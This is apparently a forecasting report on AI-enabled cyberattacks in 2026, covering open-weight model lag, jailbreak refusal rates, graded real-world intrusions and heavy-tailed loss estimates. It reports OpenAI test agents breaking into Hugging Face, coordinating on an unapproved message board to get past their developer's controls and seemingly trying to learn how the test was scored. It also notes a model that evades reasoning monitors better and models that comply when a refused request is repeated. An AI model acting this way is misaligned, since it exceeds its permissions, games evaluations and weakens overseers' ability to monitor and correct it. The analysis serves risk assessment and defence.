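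Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that reached the underlying computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

This evidence fits the first route to "Critical", which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems. A browser and an operating system are only two kinds of target, and Irregular's database flaw adds a third, so whether they count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also applied its own definition to its own model. But the decision brought delays and restrictions, so the company had a commercial reason not to make it lightly.

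The Critical label only summarizes these results, so it is not a further reason to raise the estimate. However, OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, which should lower the estimate slightly because safeguards can limit access.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. It tested two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. It measured the lag as the time between the open and closed models' release dates.

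AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. The second kind was cyber ranges, including ten runs on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was released. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

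The lower end of the 4 to 7 month estimate comes from short tasks and the upper end from long attacks, which resemble an intrusion more closely, so the spread is not a margin of error around one number. AISI considers the long-attack results weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges to test on. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

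A separate estimate, based on how long the tasks take human experts, gives a similar lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by Lyptus, puts GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The latest official measurement appears to be the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), of a Chinese model released in July. The agencies used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing exploits for 41 flaws in V8. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The Decoder gives the average for the leading US models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the hardest outcome, which the leading models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. If the flaws were equally difficult, 0 successes in 41 would put Kimi K3's success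 rate at this outcome below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

### When September's capability could be free to download

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. If open-weight models continued to lag by 4 to 7 months, they would match it between **January and April 2027**. April is the better guess for attacks on whole networks, since the seven-month figure comes from the cyber ranges. The 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months would give March to July. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the 4-to-7-month lag gives mid-March to mid-June.

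AISI warns against assuming that the lag will hold. GLM-5.2 matched February's frontier, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. A lag measured in months shows how long open-weight developers took to reach an old level, but not how hard the next level will be to reach. They might match a gradual improvement in four months but need more than a year to match a sudden one.

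Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could also lengthen the lag for the hardest tasks. The Decoder suggests it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A developer that copies a rival's model this way would get few useful outputs to train on for requests that model refuses, so restricting cyber functions may slow copying as well as misuse. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2.

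It could also be shorter if someone stole a restricted model or a leading developer released its own weights. Attackers can also make up for a weaker model with more attempts. AISI estimates that one long run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models, so the price of one Claude run buys about 71 DeepSeek runs. If each had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. Repeated attempts help more with searching for flaws in private than with attacking a live network, where failures can alert defenders, and they don't help with a task the model cannot do.

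AISI could check the lag earlier by running the best open-weight models from August to November 2026 on The Last Ones, the range Mythos Preview finished in April. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an equally capable open-weight model in that period. If none finishes the range, the lag for long attacks has grown beyond seven months, and the dates in early 2027 are probably too early.

### What safeguards and bans can show

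OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the percentage is difficult to turn into a probability of misuse. If attempts were independent, ten attempts on Astra would have a 59% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works may then be able to reuse it. But each failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account, and a long attack requires the model to comply with many requests.

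A newer model can be easier to misuse than its predecessor. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted what the models refuse. thezvi considers this only a partial fix. A forecaster should look for outside testing of each release rather than reuse the previous model's score.

Account monitoring provides information that a single refusal does not. OpenAI looks for misuse across conversations and refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Monitoring can show what people attempt on OpenAI's own service, and sometimes who they are, but it misses misuse that looks like ordinary work. A rise in the number of banned accounts could also mean either more misuse or better detection.

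A ban reduces risk only if the user doesn't open another account or switch to another model. Developers do not appear to publish how often either happens. They could estimate how many banned users return by linking new accounts to banned ones through payment details or patterns of use, but they cannot see when someone runs a downloaded model. Investigators who examine attackers' machines are more likely to find evidence of that. If 30 of every 100 banned users returned and 40 switched, the bans would stop only the other 30, though those who switched might have to use a weaker model.

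The open-weight alternatives impose few limits. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but complied when the request was repeated a few times. The benefit of banning a skilled attacker from closed models therefore depends largely on how far the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones.

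Monitoring also has to catch harm that no user intended. OpenAI checks its models' written reasoning for signs of unauthorized actions, but according to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such checks in some tests. A lack of alerts is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the newer model than for the older one.

### A lead for defenders or only a delay

Supporters of restricted release argue that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations signed an open letter warning that time to strengthen cyber defences was limited, according to The Straits Times. Some defenders are using that time, including the UK government, which is testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, according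 to *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

Critics reply that the restriction only postpones misuse, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by George Balston, urges the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such models before criminal use becomes routine. Restrictions also hinder some of the defenders they are meant to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates. An executive at the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the July breach.

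In the five-year example, seven months of safeguards lowered the risk only from 2.4% to 2.2%, which suggests the critics are mostly right about delay by itself. But if defenders use those months well enough to halve the extra risk from the open-weight model that follows, the five-year risk falls to about 1.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what defenders do with the time. A few months may be too short for organizations with old systems that are hard to patch.

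The case for a useful lead would be stronger if, by the time an open-weight model matched GPT-6 Astra, defenders had already fixed the flaws such a model finds most easily, so that successful intrusions did not rise. If attackers used the new model to exploit flaws left unpatched throughout the lead, that would favour the view that restriction only delays misuse. Evidence that attackers had been using the restricted model itself, through jailbreaks, stolen accounts or stolen weights, would count against both views, since there would have been little lead or delay.

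## Grading AI attacks on real organizations

Range tests and release decisions help a forecaster judge what attackers could do with AI, while attacks on real organizations are evidence of what they have already done. The autumn of 2026 produced a lot of this evidence. An agent that gets into hundreds of small firms through old flaws should change an estimate of a trillion-dollar event much less than one that beats a bank's security team, though news reports often present each case as a turning point. Asking the same questions about every attack helps tell such cases apart.

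### Five questions about each attack

Each answer gets a grade of low, medium or high:

1. How much did the agent do alone? Low means that it advised a person or wrote code for one. Medium means that it carried out several stages while people chose the targets or stepped in. High means that nobody intervened after the launch.
2. How well defended was the target? Low means that the attacker got in through a known flaw, a weak password or a neglected system. Medium means ordinary company security. High means a hardened target whose staff fought back during the attack.
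3. How long did access last? Low means less than a day, medium means days or weeks, and high means months or years.
4. What damage followed? Low means stolen data, or an interruption that victims recovered from within weeks. Medium means lasting harm to one organization. High means heavy losses at many organizations at once.
5. Did the attacker intend damage? Low means an accident or espionage. Medium means theft of money or extortion. High means that the attacker wanted to disrupt or destroy.

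Adding the grades into one score would be misleading, because a catastrophe requires every condition to be met. A fully autonomous attack by someone who only wants to copy documents could get a high total and still have almost no chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a similar sum to score accounts that Anthropic has banned, adding points for who the user is, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. A sum suits a company looking for dangerous users, because an account can deserve attention even if one of these is zero.

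Each grade also needs a mark for the quality of the evidence. A claim is "confirmed" if the victim, or an investigator who saw the systems or the attackers' tools, has stated it as fact. It is "alleged" if it rests on inference or on an official's statement without published findings.

### What investigators have established

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues report that the group behind it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary open-source testing tools. The agent then ran commands, moved through networks and decided what data to collect. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because the software around the model let the agent join the stages of the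 attack together. Anthropic could see what the agent did on its own service, so it has good evidence about the agent's autonomy, but it was less able to judge the victims' defences.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). No person chose to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

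In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares software before and after each security update, infers which flaw the vendor fixed, and writes and launches an attack. Investigators found the system on a server that the attackers had left exposed, along with victim data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

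*Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026) says that an AI hacked French sites by itself. The published evidence doesn't show how many sites it hacked. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor a count of successful intrusions, and that Russian-language comments in the configuration do not reliably identify the operator. Entrevue's *Autonomous AI agents used to hack French sites, Google sounds the alarm* adds that some of the AI-written attack programs did not work.

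The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, covers many attacks made with the same tool. ARTEX is an open-source system of AI agents that a developer released in July for authorized security testing. Attackers have used it since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. In South Korea, financially motivated attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

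The best-documented ARTEX case is the October compromise of ConnectWise, an American company whose products IT contractors use to manage smaller firms' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise sells a service that backs up customers' email and files, and each customer gives the service standing permission to read and change that data. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that anyone with the service's credential could sign in to every customer's tenant, which is that customer's area of Microsoft's online office software.

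Accounts of the attack's size differ. According to the FBI, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. But The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying that the group tried to sign in to that many, and that most of the targeting failed. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins in over 300. Even a successful sign-in does not show that the attackers took any data. The total number of compromised tenants is unknown.

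The reported speed also calls for caution. Microsoft's text gives 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute for the attack on the tenants, but the same figure appears as the peak of an earlier automated password-guessing campaign, in which every attempt failed. Tom's Hardware reports just over 200 sign-ins with the stolen application credentials in under four minutes, or more than 50 a minute. This was much slower than the password guessing but far more effective.

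Investigators also describe the agents' role differently. Microsoft emphasizes how little human interaction ARTEX needs, whereas Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its data as consistent with an operator steering scripted tools. A simple script can also work through a list of tenants. The attack is therefore clearly AI-linked, but it is less clear that it was AI-enabled, particularly as nobody has explained how the group stole the credential.

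In a broadcast interview on 26 November, the director of Switzerland's national cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those attacks succeeded but caused no major disruption. On 24 November, the agency had written that agents had compromised the victims in every case known at the time, and it has not explained the change. It has not identified the attackers or the tools they used.

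Even less is public about the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department detected the incident on the night of 26 November and took services offline as a precaution. The department described the incident as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access". It kept making payments and found no evidence that personal details had been compromised.

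Four days after the detection, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* stresses that the government has not named the tools and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. The next day, however, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called the attack "AI-fuelled" without qualification.

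| Case | Agent acting alone | Target's defences | Length of access | Damage | Intent to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Medium, confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Low (stolen data), confirmed | Low (espionage), alleged |
| Hugging Face, July | High, confirmed | Medium, alleged | Medium (up to three days), alleged | Unknown | Low (accident), confirmed |
| Attacks on French websites | High, alleged | Low (unpatched sites), alleged | Unknown | Low (stolen data), confirmed | Unknown |
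| ARTEX in South Korea | Medium, alleged | Low, alleged | Unknown | Low (stolen data), confirmed | Medium (money), alleged |
| ConnectWise, October | Medium, alleged | Low for customers (stolen credential), confirmed | Medium (about two days), alleged | Low (services offline), confirmed | Low (data theft), alleged |
| Five Swiss cases | Unknown, though agents took part | Low, alleged | Unknown | Low (no major disruption), confirmed | Unknown |
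| Department for Work and Pensions | Unknown, AI use alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Low (services offline), confirmed | Unknown |

No case has a high grade for defences, damage or intent. But many grades are unknown, and any of these could turn out to be high once investigators finish.

### Why the evidence shows speed more than strength

AI agents reduce the effort each attempt takes, so attackers do better by trying many targets and exploiting the ones they get into. An attacker who tries 10,000 organizations with a 1% chance at each can expect 100 break-ins. Spending the same effort on ten hardened organizations with a 5% chance at each would yield an average of 0.5 break-ins, so a criminal who wants money has little reason to choose them.

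The tools suit this approach. The FBI finds ARTEX particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. In some intrusions, endpoint protection blocked its attempts to move to more important machines. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK, the agency also found that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools did nothing ordinary attackers couldn't already do, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

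Several other cases fit the same pattern. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, but only after the attacker had broken into a company's cloud systems. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. In India, the government's computer emergency team found that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that such attacks led to unauthorized payments, though the team did not disclose the amount.

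Speed achieves little against some simple defences. Before the ConnectWise compromise, the attackers made more than 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts. None succeeded, and account lockouts stopped almost 98% of them.

The cases also provide little evidence about what the strongest models could do for an attacker. On the ARTEX systems that investigators have analysed, attackers mostly used Chinese models, particularly the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. These models' failures against stronger targets don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do without its safeguards. But if they can already break into weakly defended organizations, restricting the best closed models won't prevent attacks of this kind.

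Part of the pattern may reflect which attacks investigators can detect. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes Google's view that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces. An agent that moved slowly inside a well-defended company would leave fewer traces, and the company might not find it for months, if ever. The lack of such cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that these attacks aren't happening, especially for the past few months.

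The Hugging Face break-in is the closest to an exception. The target was a live technology company with its own security responders, and the agents got in without anyone choosing the target or guiding them. They had also coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, so they got past some of their own developer's controls. However, no one has documented Hugging Face's defences in the way that AISI documented Zero Energy's, so this is not a confirmed success against a hardened target. The attack also involved hundreds of agents running at a leading AI company, which is probably more than most criminals could afford.

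The espionage campaign is the other candidate, since its victims included governments and critical infrastructure. But important organizations are not necessarily well defended. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 news release, that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organizations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

Many organizations depended on a single weak point at ConnectWise, where one stolen credential gave access to hundreds of tenants. The backup service could change data as well as read it, so a destructive attacker could probably have deleted email and files in many of them. The group seems instead to have looked around and prepared to return, so the damage was limited partly by what the attackers wanted, which could be different next time. Recovery would have depended on the backup archives, which ConnectWise reported were intact, but customers could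 not restore anything while the service was offline.

A future attack on critical infrastructure may be less informative than its headlines suggest. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. If a forecaster reads "highly likely" as an 85% probability, the limit on updates means that such an attack can raise their estimate of catastrophe risk by at most 18% of its previous value.

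### What a rising count measures

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period, but the increase from October may have been much smaller. For example, if the months from May to October had brought 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 reports, 31 in November would exceed their total of 30 but be only about twice October's figure. ITPro gives no absolute numbers, so the actual monthly pattern is unknown.

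The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share labelled as AI-assisted × share reported

Modest growth in each factor can produce a large increase in reports. If attacks doubled while the other three factors rose by 25%, 60% and 50%, reports would rise sixfold.

Attacks probably did increase. The NCSC observed the rise directly, and some incidents caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold. The Swiss agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October, although that figure counts tools rather than attacks.

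Detection and labelling probably improved at the same time. Microsoft, Google and the FBI published descriptions of ARTEX and similar tools in October and November, so a company that had seen only a strange burst of traffic in September could recognize an AI agent by late November. Labels also depend on how an AI attack is defined. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, an agency that counts any use of AI will eventually count every cyberattack, and the trend will not be evidence of anything about AI.

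Victims' willingness to report attacks also changes over time. Companies that had kept quiet may come forward once an agency publishes guidance and other victims speak publicly. A planned UK law will require organizations that provide essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which will probably raise the number of reports even if the number of attacks stays the same. Forecasters should note when the law takes effect and avoid comparing counts from before and after that date.

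Voluntary reports also distort success rates because they can leave out failed attacks. Of the five reported Swiss attacks, four succeeded, a rate of 80%. If agents had attacked 200 Swiss companies and broken into four, and only one of the other 196 had noticed and reported the attempt, the agency would have received the same five reports, but the true success rate would have been 2%.

Counts from AI developers have similar problems. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used the model to move between machines inside a network. This share is a useful baseline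 from before ARTEX, because growth in it would show agents doing more of the work that follows a break-in.

Several checks could show whether attacks are increasing or just being counted better. Amazon runs decoy systems, which recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Decoys record attacks even if no victim notices or reports them, so if the number and type of decoys stay constant, a rise in recorded attacks suggests a real rise in attempts. Agencies could also apply November's detection rules to stored logs from the summer. If they found many missed AI-assisted attacks, much of the apparent growth would disappear. Finally, if reports of AI-assisted attacks rise while total intrusions stay flat, attackers may just be using new tools for attacks they would have made anyway.

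For now, the November count justifies only a small update. If a jump this large had a 70% chance of occurring given a catastrophe by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4. That would raise an estimate of 0.9% to about 1.3%. A rise in confirmed AI-enabled intrusions into hardened targets would warrant a much higher ratio, even if the count went only from zero to three.

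### Access that states hold in reserve

Some intruders break into networks and then do nothing visible. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some American critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. That access began before capable AI agents existed, so the case doesn't show what AI adds. It does help in judging intent, the link for which the graded cases provide the least evidence, because a state that prepares to disrupt water or power has at least planned for destruction.

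When judging whether intruders plan sabotage, where they have access matters more than how long they keep it. A spy has good reasons to stay in a ministry's mailboxes for years, but a water company's control system contains little worth stealing, so a long stay there suggests preparation for sabotage. The ConnectWise intruders added credentials valid until 2028 in at least one tenant, which gave them a way to return. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* reports that Huntress found and removed the rogue credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* gives data theft as the group's main objective, so these credentials are only weak evidence of a plan to cause disruption.

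If a state used such access to cause even a brief outage, it would show that the state was willing and the access worked. In the earlier six-link example, raising the chance of a destructive attacker from 0.1 to 0.2 doubled the estimate, and a deliberate outage in peacetime could justify at least that large an increase in the chance. The same outage during a war between the two countries would be less surprising and weaker evidence of peacetime intent. The time victims took to restore service would also be evidence about recovery. To treat the outage as evidence about AI-enabled catastrophe, investigators would still have to show that AI made a difference, for example by letting the group hold and use access at far more sites than its staff could manage.

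Repeated removal of intruders is harder to interpret because it shows both that defenders can find them and that they keep coming back. The estimate should fall if successive searches find fewer and newer footholds (places where an intruder still has access), because intruders would have less time to prepare. If searches keep finding footholds several years old, defenders are probably missing others, and the estimate should rise.

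Two independent searches of the same networks would allow a rough estimate of how many footholds remain undetected. Suppose one team finds 20 footholds, another finds 15 by a different method, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so its 15 are probably about half of all the footholds, and the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five undetected. The real number left is likely to be higher, because both methods can miss a very well-hidden foothold.

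### The pattern that would lower the estimate

A forecaster should lower the estimate if capable agents make many attempts, defenders detect them reliably and the damage stays contained. An attack on the AI company Perplexity in late October and early November partly fits this pattern. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an agent working almost entirely on its own spent two weeks trying to obtain cloud credentials. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and once sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When defences blocked one method, it tried others, but it never reached internal services or private customer data.

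This description of Perplexity's defence comes from the company itself. Its agent platform first flagged the activity on 2 November, at least five days after the first accounts appeared. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, so the wider campaign did not fail. The result seems to have depended heavily on which company the agent attacked, which is again consistent with agents succeeding mainly against weaker defences.

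One failed attack is weak evidence that the risk is low, but many failures would be stronger evidence. Suppose a capable agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a well-defended company in a dangerous world and a 1% chance in a safer one. One failure favours the safer world by only 1.1 to 1, while thirty independent failures without a success favour it by about 17 to 1. If defenders notice only half of the successful break-ins, however, thirty attacks with no known success favour it by about 4 to 1. A lack of known successes is therefore much weaker evidence when detection is poor. These ratios apply only to the chance of an intrusion, so the estimate of catastrophe would fall by less.

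Detection can also stop an attack before it starts. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this. An incident like this should raise a forecaster's estimates of both attackers' and defenders' capabilities, so it could raise or lower their overall estimate of catastrophe risk.

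Graders need to define containment in advance because the same response can look like success or failure. The Department for Work and Pensions switched off services and kept paying benefits, which limited the harm. An executive at the security company Illumio praised the decision in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* but called such shutdowns a "symptom of limited containment", since an organization that can't tell how far an intruder has got may have to switch off everything.

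A forecaster could count an attack as contained if serious damage stays within the first organization, essential services return within a week, and a later search finds no surviving access. It is not yet clear whether the ConnectWise breach meets the third condition. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk* reports that the company disabled the compromised applications on 17 October and saw no successful activity after that in the environments it monitored. But ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports ConnectWise's warning that disabling the applications did not reverse any changes the attackers had already made inside customers' tenants.

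## Judging what a $100 billion event would show

None of the attacks graded above caused anywhere near $100 billion in damage. An AI-linked event of that size would be by far the most expensive cyber incident on record, and many people would take it as proof that a catastrophe was coming. How much it should raise a forecaster's estimate depends mostly on what they believed beforehand and how the damage happened.

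### The largest losses so far

Analysts have measured the largest cyber losses in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 cost about $1 billion, though published estimates run from a few hundred million dollars to $4 billion. The usual figure for NotPetya, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment rather than an audit of the victims' losses.

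More recent figures have clearer methods but cover different victims. In February 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for that year at about $3.1 billion. That figure excludes the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion, but only for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack that halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), including losses at suppliers and dealers.

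The largest recent loss is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance put it at $6.3 billion, which Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives as $6.34 billion. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated $5.9 billion at the time of the theft (The National, *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft*, 2026). The FBI put it at "more than $6 billion" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). These figures are close enough to treat the amount stolen as settled. The final loss will be lower, because Binance's partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, leaving about $3.45 billion (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026).

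On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools while taking over two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers carried out every other step in familiar ways, and added, "None of it required a model." The theft is therefore AI-linked, but the evidence so far does not show that it was AI-enabled. The investigation was still open in early November.

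| Event | Loss | What the figure counts | $100 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Worldwide damage, government estimate | 10 |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Assets stolen, before recoveries | 16 |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the largest US companies | 19 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | The owner's costs | 32 |
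| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | Losses of the company, suppliers and dealers | 40 |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Assets stolen from another exchange | 67 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $1 billion | Worldwide damage, rough estimate | 100 |

All seven losses together come to about $30 billion, less than a third of the $100 billion threshold. Natural disasters give a better sense of the scale of a $100 billion loss. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an estimate that Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's yearly output.

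### What an attack on this scale would take

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* is the most detailed public analysis of one way an attack could cause $100 billion in damage. It estimates that the attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is $143 per person per day, or about 60% of US economic output per person, so the estimate seems to allow for some activity continuing or catching up later. The cost of a blackout this large is very uncertain. A scenario by Lloyd's and Cambridge, summarized in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, has 93 million people without power and losses of up to $1 trillion.

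GovAI's researchers examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading failure and then stop operators from restoring power. The main obstacle to both is organizational, because attackers would have to combine several kinds of skill against dozens or even hundreds of targets. Neither route depends on a single difficult technical step.

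Disabling many sites at once is hard. If a plan works only when 50 sites fail together, and the attackers have an independent 90% chance at each, it works about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per site, it works about 61% of the time. A real plan could survive some failures, but small gains in reliability would still matter a great deal. AI agents might help more with attacking many sites reliably than with any one exploit, since one group could run many agents in parallel. Testing whether a model can produce a single exploit does not measure that ability.

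GovAI nevertheless considers the $100 billion grid attack a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other fields. The strongest states may already have the capacity, but fear of retaliation or escalation discourages them from using it outside a war. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, for example, the attacker cuts power to about 1 million customers and tries to keep the damage below the level that would make retaliation certain. If a state blacked out 100 million people in peacetime, its willingness to do so would be more surprising than its ability.

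The $10 billion version looks qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests it may give more useful thresholds for safeguards. It would also give forecasters evidence sooner.

### How often $100 billion becomes $1 trillion

The Binance theft illustrates a heavy tail, a pattern of losses in which a few extreme events account for much of the total. Hackers and fraudsters cost the cryptocurrency industry about $22.7 billion from 2011 to March 2025, by a count that The National cites. The Binance theft then took more than a quarter as much in a single night, four times the previous record.

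Analysts often describe such losses with a power law, the formula used earlier to compare thresholds, in which the chance of a loss above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). Given that an event has already cost more than $100 billion, the chance that it also costs more than $1 trillion is

(1,000 / 100)^(−α) = 10^(−α).

This is 25% if α is 0.6, 10% if α is 1 and 3% if α is 1.5. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

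Most published exponents come from data breaches. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found an exponent of about 0.7 for identities lost per breach. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found that it fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Taken at face value, exponents of 0.7 and 0.37 would give chances of 20% and 43%.

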